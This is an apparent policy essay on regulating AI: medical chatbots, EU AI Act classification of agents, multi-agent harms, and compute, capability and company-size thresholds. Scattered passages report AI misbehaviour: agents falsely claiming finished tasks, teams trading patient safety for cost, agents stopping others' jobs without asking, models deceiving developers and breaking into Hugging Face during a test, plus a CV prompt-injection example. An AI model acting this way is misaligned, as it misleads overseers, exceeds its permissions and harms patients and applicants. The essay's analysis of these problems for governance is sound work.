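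One objection to regulating general chatbots as medical devices is that they are hard to test, because the FDA authorises a device on evidence for a specific purpose. If a chatbot's maker had to test 1,000 conditions with 300 cases each, it would need 300,000 graded answers, and perhaps as many again for the next version. Many companies would instead train their models to refuse medical questions, and people would lose good advice along with bad. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the agency not to use "device" for tools outside the legal definition and warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

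The testing problem is real but probably not decisive, since medical schools don't examine doctors on every possible patient either. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that considered a "competency-based" evaluation of generative AI devices, inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials (quoted by RAPS in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). By November the paper had drawn more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper would not settle the status of general chatbots, because it is about products that are already devices and proposes no change of policy, according to the FDA's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

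Review before sale and reporting after harm are separate duties, though both sides tend to treat device status as all or nothing. Makers of most class I devices only have to report harm. The FDA could treat a chatbot sold for health questions as a device, waive the review and still require reports of deaths and serious injuries. This seems better than the present arrangement. The agency can already consider a product's design as well as its disclaimer. Extending the reporting requirement to fully general chatbots would be harder to justify under the current definition of a device and might need a new law.

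Such a duty would still miss many cases because a chatbot company sees only the conversation, whereas a hospital knows when a patient has died. If the woman with the clot never comes back to the chat, the company can't tell whether she recovered.

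## Do AI agents slip between categories?

AI agents rarely fall outside the EU AI Act, because almost any agent meets the Act's definition of an AI system. Whether an agent is high-risk is less certain. An agent performs many actions in a row, and its classification can depend on whether someone looks at a single action, the whole job or the purpose its provider declared. Harm that arises when several people's agents interact may not fit any category.

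Suppose a company sells an AI agent for office work, and a clinic manager tells it to fill a nursing vacancy. The agent writes the advertisement, searches professional websites for suitable profiles, ranks the candidates, sends rejections and books interviews. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruitment agent with much the same functions and classes it as high-risk. An official who classified each action separately would get a more mixed result.

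### One vacancy, three answers

| Action | Likely status if classified alone |
|---|---|
| Writing the advertisement | Exempt if the manager supplies the tasks and qualifications; high-risk if the agent chooses the qualifications |
| Searching for profiles | High-risk |
| Ranking candidates | High-risk |
| Sending rejections | Probably exempt if a person has decided whom to reject; high-risk if the agent decides |
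| Booking interviews | Probably exempt if everyone on the shortlist gets the same choice of times; high-risk if applicants' characteristics affect the booking |

The entries for writing, searching and ranking follow worked examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. The other two mostly apply the draft's general rule that an exempt task must not materially influence a decision. The draft is right to be strict about advertisements, because an agent that derives the qualifications from past hires could discourage some groups from applying.

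When the workflow is assessed as a whole, the agent is high-risk, and so are its clerical parts. Paragraph 75 of the draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, so a part that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption. The same rule applies to agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Procedural functions can stay exempt if they are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into the decision.

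The same agent can be high-risk or not, depending on the purpose the company declares. If the company sells it for recruitment, it is high-risk before anyone has used it. If the company sells it for office work and consistently excludes hiring, it is probably not high-risk, even though the clinic's agent performs the same five actions. In that case, the clinic may take on a provider's duties under Article 25.

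This agent could therefore have two to five high-risk entries in a register of actions. It would have one in a register of workflows, and one or none in a register of declared purposes.

Classifying the whole workflow seems best, because harmless-looking actions can add up to a harmful decision. Suppose an AI agent invites all 40 applicants who hold a nursing licence, gives the six interview slots to the first who reply, and sends the other 34 a rejection. It hasn't scored or ranked anyone, and each step looks clerical, but together the steps decide who gets an interview. They favour applicants who can check their email during the day over those on shift.

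BSA objects that the combined-systems rule could make one company's low-risk tool high-risk because of what another company builds with it. Suppose the agent books interviews through a separate firm's AI scheduling tool. Under paragraph 90, a system that does only a narrow procedural task is still high-risk if it is part of such a combination. Read literally, this could give the scheduling firm a provider's duties because of a clinic it has never heard of. The exception for separable functions might protect the firm, but BSA considers "genuinely separable" too vague to apply.

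BSA is right that the final guidelines should name who must meet the duties, and the obvious candidate is whoever assembles the parts into a recruitment agent. Assigning them the duties would keep the rule's main benefit. Horion, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says the rule prevents "artificial segmentation", in which a provider splits a system into modules and claims an exemption for each.

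### When the provider does not know the use

A provider has to classify a system before it goes on sale, which is reasonable for a program that only ranks job applicants. But an office agent may draft letters for one customer and hire nurses for another.

According to Nannini and colleagues, companies that sell general agent platforms can either exclude sensitive uses through both contracts and technical limits, or build the product to meet the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger. Technical limits are sometimes easier to set for an agent than for a chatbot, because the provider controls which outside tools the agent can reach. For example, the provider could refuse to connect the agent to software for tracking applicants. But a small clinic can hire a nurse using only email and a calendar, and an office agent would be of little use without those tools.

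The law firm Wilson Sonsini also reads the draft as saying that foreseeable misuse is not by itself part of a system's intended purpose. So if the clinic ignores a clear exclusion, the company's classification can remain correct even while its agent rejects applicants, and the regulator's information would be out of date from the day the manager typed the instruction.

### When an agent starts a listed use by itself

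The manager in the vacancy example knows that she is recruiting. She might instead tell the agent only to make sure the ward has enough nurses in March. The agent could then offer overtime to all existing staff, or it could advertise a post and rank the applicants. The second option is a use listed in Annex III, but neither the agent's provider nor the manager chose it.

AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* recommends that teams review an agent's classification whenever they change its purpose, data access, tools or affected users. Its example is a document summariser that somebody connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. This is good advice, but it depends on a person making a change that prompts the review. On the ward, nobody changed a setting, and the agent found a new way to use the email and list of nursing websites it already had.

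It is also unclear who would be responsible. Article 25 applies to someone who changes a system's purpose, and a manager who asks for enough nurses could fairly say that she has not changed it. Nannini and colleagues discuss a related uncertainty about when an agent's changing behaviour amounts to a "substantial modification" of the product. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. That conclusion applies only to agents already classified as high-risk, which the agent on the ward never was.

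### Classifying each action as it happens

Nannini and colleagues suggest a way to classify an agent's actions while it runs. Their scheme has four levels, shown here with the nursing vacancy.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | Human resources |
| Process | Recruitment |
| Decision type | Rejecting an applicant |
| Action | Emailing a rejection to one applicant who scored just below the cut-off |

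Each level of the scheme inherits the legal tags, risk ratings and responsible people of the level above, unless someone has set an exception. When the agent proposes an action, software finds where the action belongs in the scheme and adds live information, such as the model's confidence and whom the action affects. The action's place in the scheme and this live information together determine how closely a person has to supervise. For example, a person might review a routine action afterwards but have to approve a riskier one before it goes ahead.

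The useful part is that an action inherits the tags of the process it belongs to. Sending an email is harmless in general, but an email sent as part of recruitment would carry the recruitment tags. The agent could also hold back a borderline rejection for a person to decide and, in the meantime, book interviews that do not depend on the outcome.

Approval by exception saves a lot of work. If the agent plans 290 rejections and 15 of those applicants scored close to the cut-off, the manager reads 15 files instead of 290. But if a biased model gives very low scores to nurses who trained abroad, their rejections will look like clear cases and go out unread. The clinic would therefore also need to check a random sample of the other 275.

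This kind of classification requires much more detailed records than a register does. Nannini and colleagues want an audit trail of the tools an agent calls, the permissions it has, the data it reads and the results. They also want the trail to distinguish the user's actions from the agent's own. To check the classification, an inspector would also need the category the software assigned, the version of the scheme it used, the live readings at that moment and the name of anyone who approved the action.

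These records should come from the tools, not from the agent's own account of its work. Nannini and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents in which some reported finishing a task when the state of the computer system showed they had not. A log based on such reports could show 290 rejections when the agent had sent only 200.

The scheme has two weaknesses. Somebody has to write the categories in advance, so an unforeseen action may not fit any of them. The software also has to recognise which process an action belongs to. If it files the ward's new advertisement under general correspondence, every later action will inherit the wrong tags. Nannini and colleagues say that no existing software can set the level of supervision for each action in this way, so nobody yet knows how often it would make such mistakes.

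A regulator could not read every company's logs, but it could ask for totals. If the office agent's provider had to report each month how many actions fell under each Annex III use, officials might learn that customers had used the agent to reject 40,000 job applicants. These reports would reveal uses missing from the provider's declared purpose, as long as the provider could count actions without collecting the applicants' names or the contents of every email.

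### Harm that no single agent causes

An agent can do its own part properly and still contribute to a bad result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Anthropic models to compare single agents with teams built on the same model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even with no false alarms. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

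In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents that could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, in which a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap (3 points), while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A good result on one task therefore doesn't show that a team will be safe on another.

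Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole. They had another AI model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, the sepsis detection rate was about 24 points higher for programs written by a single agent than for those written by a team. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This is a correlation, and it was much weaker for the recommender, but it is consistent with what happened when the researchers changed the teams.

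Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the review was about safety, and neither did a group chat. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change anybody's code. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. It also worked on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6, which still had a gap of 8 points. An ethics lead had a similar effect in a third set of tasks, in which teams wrote consulting proposals.

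Because the two goals conflicted, a lower safety score usually went with a lower cost, so the teams had in effect chosen savings over patients rather than failed through incompetence. A program that treated everybody would have had a perfect safety score. The researchers chose tasks on which an earlier study had found that teams did worse, so the results can't show how common the problem is.

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different person and had to share something. In each of 77 scenarios across four settings, it compared separate agents with one coordinator that served everybody, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

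| What the users share | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of merged changes, relative to the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| A group order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice the rate of separate agents | – |

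The causes differed between settings. In the computing-budget setting, agents in larger groups often did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. The OpenAI and Alibaba models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the group bookings, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering only about half to two-thirds of the time.

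The remedies also differed by task. A lead agent helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to group bookings. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages worked better for bookings. Under this rule, Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of previously failed cases, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without it. In the clinic, firmer booking instructions raised the separate agents' success from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. More communication does not always help, since Opus 5 agents in the clinic did better without direct messages.

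Agents can also get in each other's way without communicating. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 GPT agents chose between roads. When given a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way, but less completely. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

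Recruitment could go wrong in similar ways. Suppose the clinic uses nine agents, including one that writes the advertisement, one that searches profiles and one that ranks candidates. Even if each did its part well, the process could exclude nearly every applicant over 50 because no agent was assigned to check the overall result. Or the agents of ten hospitals could all read the same report about a nursing shortage in one city and send offers to the same few people.

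The combined-systems rule deals with the first case but probably not the second. The clinic's nine agents serve one purpose, so under paragraph 75 they are one high-risk system, and its provider has to manage the risks of the whole. The ten hospitals have separate purposes and separate agents, possibly from different companies. Each hospital's recruitment agent may be high-risk, but the crowding between them is not part of any one system, so no provider has to manage it. An agent that books hotel rooms or shares a computing budget would usually not be high-risk.

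Incident records have a similar problem, because a failure between agents has no single product that a report could name.

### Is it enough that the Act covers agents?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act suits AI agents poorly because its rules depend on three conditions that agents make uncertain. Regulators must be able to identify a system's boundaries when it goes on sale, its risks must stay fairly stable, and responsibility must divide clearly between the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer.

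Their most detailed argument concerns accuracy. The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and providers to declare that level in the instructions. Measuring accuracy requires a clear standard of what is correct, a difficulty Wang and colleagues raised about general-purpose models. A program that reads nursing licences either gets the expiry date right or doesn't, but there is no similar standard for filling a vacancy. An agent might find a competent nurse within a week, but only after bothering 5,000 people and overlooking three better applicants.

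The provider could measure the agent's error rate on each step, but small error rates add up over a long job. The agent may also complete 50 steps correctly in a job it should not have done.

Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate uneven competence with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. An improved version later lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices and gave away a games console. Newer models would probably run the machine better, but a single accuracy figure would still describe such uneven performance poorly.

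The argument about accuracy also applies to systems other than agents. In another example, an agent allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local policy can conflict. An ordinary scoring program would face the same conflict. Unlike that program, an agent takes a long series of actions whose order and side effects matter as much as the final result.

The Act also requires robustness, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider more suitable because it concerns how a system behaves as conditions change. But the Act describes robustness mainly in terms of technical faults, with remedies such as backup systems. This could miss cases like that of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing algorithms learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense without any component breaking down. The duty to manage risks continuously is better suited to such cases, but it covers only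 risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. Deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions, mainly have to monitor the agent and keep logs.

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category, but the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive when the Commission assesses whether the model poses systemic risk. The Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

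These positions are compatible, because the Commission is addressing whether the rules apply to agents, while Gardhouse and colleagues are asking how well they work. The Commission is right about the definitions, and a separate legal category for agents would cause new disputes, since there is no agreed point at which a chatbot with a few tools becomes an agent. But the rules can cover an agent without making it visible. If the clinic's agent counts only as an office assistant, it mainly has to meet transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI, and nobody has to enter it in the EU database.

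The rules for models fill part of this gap. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Code of Practice calls for signatories to consider coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems. A model's provider may therefore test whether its agents collude, although it can't test every combination of tools and permissions customers will create. The clinic knows which tools its agent has, but it has no duty to consider these risks unless the agent is high-risk, and even then its duties are light.

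### Frameworks outside the EU

The United States and Singapore have started from how people can control an agent rather than what it is used for. Nannini and colleagues report that NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its request for comments, which closed on March 9, covered subjects such as how to identify an agent to other computer systems, how to stop hidden instructions in a web page from redirecting it, and how to deal with agents that satisfy the wording of a goal but defeat its purpose. For the clinic, this kind of work would address whether the agent has its own login and whether an applicant could hide the words "rank this candidate first" in a CV.

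Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it, and to choose checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. The clinic might let its agent draft rejections but not send them.

Unlike a list of uses, both approaches let the clinic restrict an agent's permissions, or give it a separate login, without first deciding whether it is a recruitment tool. They therefore also work when an agent moves into a use that nobody planned. They are less helpful to outsiders. An approval at a checkpoint leaves a record inside the clinic, but neither a rejected applicant nor a regulator would learn from it that an agent had handled the vacancy.

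International standards lack something more basic, an agreed definition of an agent. The standards body ISO is revising its AI vocabulary and is expected to add one. Its 2025 standard on impact assessment also works best for a single agent, according to Nannini and colleagues. If the clinic's agent passes the search for profiles to a second agent, the assessment may leave out the people whose profiles the second agent reads and discards. Those people never applied for the job, so they would have no rejection to complain about.

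## Would classifying AI by something other than task reveal more?

Regulators could classify AI by how much computation went into training it, what it can do in tests, what harm it might cause, how freely it acts, or which company built it. Each would reveal some risks that a task list misses, but most would also hide systems that a task list would easily cover, such as a small program that decides who gets a job interview.

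### The Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix

*The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier attempts to classify AI systems and finds that they followed three models. A Switch treats each system as either in scope or out of scope. The paper's example is a definition from the engineering association IEEE, which covers computer systems that act with some autonomy and adapt to their context. A Ladder sorts systems into tiers of risk, with stricter rules at each higher tier. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a five-tier Ladder in 2018, ranging from no special measures to a ban. A Matrix describes a system on several dimensions, as the OECD's framework does.

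Mökander and colleagues judge the models by how well they fit their purpose, how simple they are and how long they last. A Switch is simple but often covers too many systems or too few. A Ladder fits better and lasts well, but somebody has to estimate the risk first, and managers who want to avoid delays have a reason to underestimate it. A Matrix describes systems most fully but takes the most work, and its categories can become outdated.

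A set of risk tiers stays useful over time only if the rule for assigning systems to them does too. The German proposal assigned systems by the likelihood and severity of harm, criteria that would apply to any technology. The EU's AI Act also has tiers, but it fills the high-risk tier largely from a list of uses, and that list can become outdated.

The three models provide only a structure, so a regulator still has to choose what to measure. A Switch, for example, could depend on a system's task, its training or the size of the company that made it.

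### Four products compared

The choice makes a large difference for these four invented products:

- a résumé screener that a small company trained on past hiring decisions
- a companion chatbot from a start-up that rents a large developer's model
- an open-weight model, which anybody can download, with advanced biology skills; a small laboratory trained it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- an office agent with access to email and calendars, which a large developer runs on its own model and sells with hiring and other high-risk uses excluded

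Assume that the large developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train each of its models.

| Basis | Résumé screener | Companion chatbot | Open biology model | Office agent | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task or use (EU high-risk list) | Covered | Usually not | Not covered | Probably not | Anyone who can read the sales material |
| Training compute | Not covered | Only the rented model | Covered in the EU, but not in California or South Korea | Its model is covered | The developer, perhaps its cloud supplier |
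| Tested capability | Not covered | Only the rented model, if it has a dangerous skill | Covered, if somebody tests its biology | Its model, if it has a dangerous skill | Testers with access to the model |
| Type of harm | Covered, if discrimination counts | Covered, if psychological harm counts | Covered, if mass casualties count | Depends on the job it gets | Investigators, usually afterwards |
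| Autonomy and tools | Not covered if a recruiter decides | Not covered if it only talks | Not covered until somebody gives it tools | Covered | Whoever holds the settings and logs |
| Company (over $1 billion a year on AI research) | Not covered | Only the rented model's developer | Not covered | Covered | Auditors with access to the accounts |

A task list covers the résumé screener most easily, but classifying by compute, capability or company size misses it. The biology model is probably the most dangerous of the four, yet neither the task list nor the company-size rule covers it. Classifying by harm could cover all four, but only if the regulator lists the right harms and can predict them.

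### Training compute

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, classifies AI by the amount of computation used in training. It defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its science ministry also set the threshold for "high-performance" AI at 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), and operators of systems above it may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results.

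Compute thresholds are popular for good reasons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold exempts small developers. Compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas test results come only after development.

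But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) says that better algorithms halve this requirement about every eight months, or reduce it roughly 2.8-fold each year.

Suppose a dangerous skill requires 10²⁶ operations today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a developer will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, well below the Californian and Korean thresholds and barely above the EU's. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the developer will need about 2.8 × 10²² after two years, below all three thresholds. Because this range is so wide, lawmakers could not safely write a fixed yearly reduction into the law.

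A fixed threshold can therefore end up excluding small models that have become dangerous while still including large ones that are no longer unusual.

Developers can also use more computation after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try many answers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers once might need only 10²⁴ when the model is run this way. None of the EU, US and British thresholds that Ansari reviews counts this extra computation.

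Even the training total can be disputed. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) asks whether the total should include failed runs, or the computation that another model used to generate training data. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition doesn't mention generated data. If a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on training and 2 × 10²⁵ on generating the data, the model is a frontier model only if both count.

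Compute is still useful for choosing which models to test first, and Ansari recommends it as a pre-screen, but low compute is a poor reason to leave a model untested.

### Tested capability

Testing a model's skills comes closer to measuring the danger it poses. The California report compares this with the US limit on lead in children's products, which a laboratory can check. But there is no agreed unit for skill at designing a virus, as there is for lead.

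SB 53 leaves much of this problem to large developers, who must define their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and publish how they do it. Two companies could therefore get the same result on the same biology test and classify their models differently. In November 2026, California officials recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law. Illinois has gone further than California's current law by becoming the first state to require outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

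A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous skills would give developers a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this objection, and New York's hiring audits suggest it is realistic, since some employers there paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Requiring developers to test every model above a modest compute threshold for these skills would remove most of this incentive, because they could no longer keep a model out of the regulated category by not testing it.

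Timing matters more for the open biology model, because once the laboratory has released it, nobody can recall the copies, even though any qualified outsider can then test it. A capability test would not help much with the résumé screener, since a program can discriminate without performing well at any task.

### Type of harm

SB 53 also defines "catastrophic risk" by harm, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

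This definition focuses on extreme events and excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a companion chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, the total would exceed the threshold but no single incident would. A résumé screener that wrongly rejected 100,000 people would fall far below the threshold.

The law's incident reporting rules have a similar gap. A developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would have needed another ground for reporting it, such as serious deception by the models. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's November recommendations include broader incident reporting.

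Harm categories work better for classifying incidents than for approving products before they go on sale. The California report argues that a system for reporting harm can reveal new sources of risk without regulators having to name each one beforehand. Approval has to rely on a forecast of harm, which the company usually makes.

### Autonomy and tools

An office agent that can send email poses different risks from the same model in a chat window. Ansari argues that an agent's capability can lie as much in its tools and memory as in its model. Classifying systems by their permissions would record that difference, and Singapore's voluntary framework for agents already focuses on permissions.

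California may go further for one kind of autonomy. The November recommendations would give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. "Without human input" would need a careful definition, because a company could have an employee click "approve" on every design and claim human input.

Checking an agent's autonomy requires access to its settings and logs. Ansari rated 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or controlling AI in use, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But those methods are ready only if the company cooperates and users have no more than moderate skill. The laboratory's biology model is even harder to check, because when people run it on their own computers, no provider keeps a log.

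Autonomy is also a poor measure of the risk from a companion chatbot, which could persuade a lonely teenager to stop seeing friends even without tools.

### The company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want laws on frontier AI to apply to large developers as a whole. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general AI models. They compare such developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

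The main advantage of regulating large developers instead of individual models is that the law could cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages the security system. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as new. They could require every large developer to report regularly on what it had found in any of its models.

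SB 53 regulates companies by both the models they train and their revenue. Any company that trains a frontier model has some duties, such as reporting critical incidents, but the heaviest apply only if the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid those duties by splitting itself up.

Revenue is easier to verify than research spending but fits the purpose less well. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $50 million in sales could train one of the world's most capable models without becoming a "large frontier developer". Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it, but auditors would have to separate research on general models from everything else the company does. Any fixed threshold also creates what some observers, according to Brookings, call a regulatory cliff, since a company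 with $490 million in revenue has a reason to stop growing that year.

This approach has spread in 2026. New York and Illinois now have frontier laws as well, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and KPMG estimates that only a few companies currently meet the thresholds. Lawfare reports that the federal executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer. In California, however, it is still unsettled which companies to cover, and the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats this as one of the main choices in putting SB 53 into practice.

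None of this helps with the small laboratory's biology model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. California's legislature likewise acknowledged in SB 53 that such models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### Why keep a task list?

Critics of task lists tend to understate their advantages. A company planning to sell software that ranks job applicants can find recruitment on the EU's list before it writes any code. Mökander and colleagues point out that a firm can tolerate some ambiguity in its internal rules, but a court has to determine exactly which systems a law affects.

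Having no published list can be much worse. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint, says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. If that is right, developers can't tell what would make a model acceptable, and the public can't tell which danger officials had in mind.

A task list can also keep burdens proportionate by regulating a hiring tool without regulating a spelling checker that runs on the same model. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this works in practice. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

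They describe the bill as exempting small businesses, so the example should have been a larger employer. The objection then stands, but it applies to the bill's very broad definition of a decision. A narrower list with clear exceptions would avoid most of the problem, though such exceptions have caused much argument in the EU.

Task categories also show who is at risk. "Recruitment" affects job applicants and "credit scoring" affects borrowers, but a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations doesn't identify any particular group. California has separate laws on companion chatbots, a category that a parent can recognise without knowing how the model was trained.

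A task list is easier for outsiders to challenge than a compute figure. Women with HIV could read the CDC's list of illnesses, see that theirs were missing and campaign to change it. A driver can ask why the EU lists life and health insurance but not car insurance. Few outsiders could dispute a developer's statement that it used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations rather than 1.1 × 10²⁶.

These advantages are strongest for products with one declared purpose. An office agent has no such purpose, so the list gives less certainty to its maker and less protection to people applying for jobs with its users. People can also challenge a classification only if they know the system was used on them, and rejected applicants rarely know this.

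Some dangers arise before anyone puts a model to use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that learns during training to deceive its developer. A user probably couldn't detect this, and might be the one deceived. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer had chosen a task for them. Lawmakers would need to add rules about models or developers to cover these cases, but they should still keep hiring on the list of regulated uses.

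### Can several dimensions work in law?

A register can describe each system on many dimensions, much as Ranganathan's cataloguers described a book by its facets. A law must turn that description into a yes-or-no decision, which is harder. Five dimensions with three levels each give 243 combinations (3⁵), and no legislature will write a rule for every one.

A classification could instead combine the dimensions into a single score, but then someone has to decide how much autonomy should count the same as a given level of biological skill. A company whose system scored just over the threshold could also lower the score on whichever dimension was easiest to change, even if that did little for safety.

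South Korea uses separate triggers for different sets of duties. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes three tracks: transparency duties for generative AI, safety duties for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. Operators of high-impact AI must also make efforts to assess its effects on fundamental rights, according to Cooley. One system can be both high-performance and high-impact, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, and it then has both sets of duties.

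Tying each duty to the fact most relevant to it seems the most workable arrangement, because a mistake about one fact doesn't cancel the other duties. If a company undercounts its training compute, it may escape the safety rules for advanced models, but the rules for hiring tools still apply to its hiring tool.

SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with both a frontier model and high revenue, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either threshold. Requiring only one of the two would close that gap but would also cover every supermarket chain with $500 million in sales. A better rule would still require a frontier model but accept either high revenue or high research spending as the second condition.

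Separate triggers can miss a danger that comes from a combination. A model with moderate hacking skills may be fairly harmless in a chat window, and an agent with a bank's passwords may be safe if it can only check balances. A system with both the skills and the passwords could do serious harm, even though neither would reach a threshold alone. Lawmakers can add a rule for that combination only if they anticipate it.

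Applying each trigger also requires some judgement. South Korea's decree takes account of the area of use, the effect on fundamental rights, and the severity and frequency of the risk when it defines high-impact AI. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether frequent small losses or rare large ones make a tool high-impact. A regulator could give companies a binding answer before they sell a product, and publish its reasons so that a competitor, or someone the tool had rejected, could challenge them.

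## How should the categories be revised as capabilities change?

Anyone who maintains a list of categories has to settle who may propose a change, what evidence a change requires, who decides, and what happens to the old records. The table compares three established procedures with the one for revising Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

| | Diseases (ICD) | Library classes (Dewey) | New kinds of medical device (FDA) | EU high-risk uses |
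|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Anyone who registers on the World Health Organization's website | Mostly the editors; libraries can suggest changes | The device's maker | The European Commission |
| Evidence | A medical or statistical need | New literature, or a class that no longer fits it | Data on safety and effectiveness | A risk at least as great as that of uses already listed |
| Who decides | The WHO, with expert advisers; member states for a whole new revision | The editors, with an advisory committee | The FDA | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
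| Time | One to five years; days in an emergency | Several years for a whole class | A target of 150 days, not counting pauses | Three to six months after the Commission decides |
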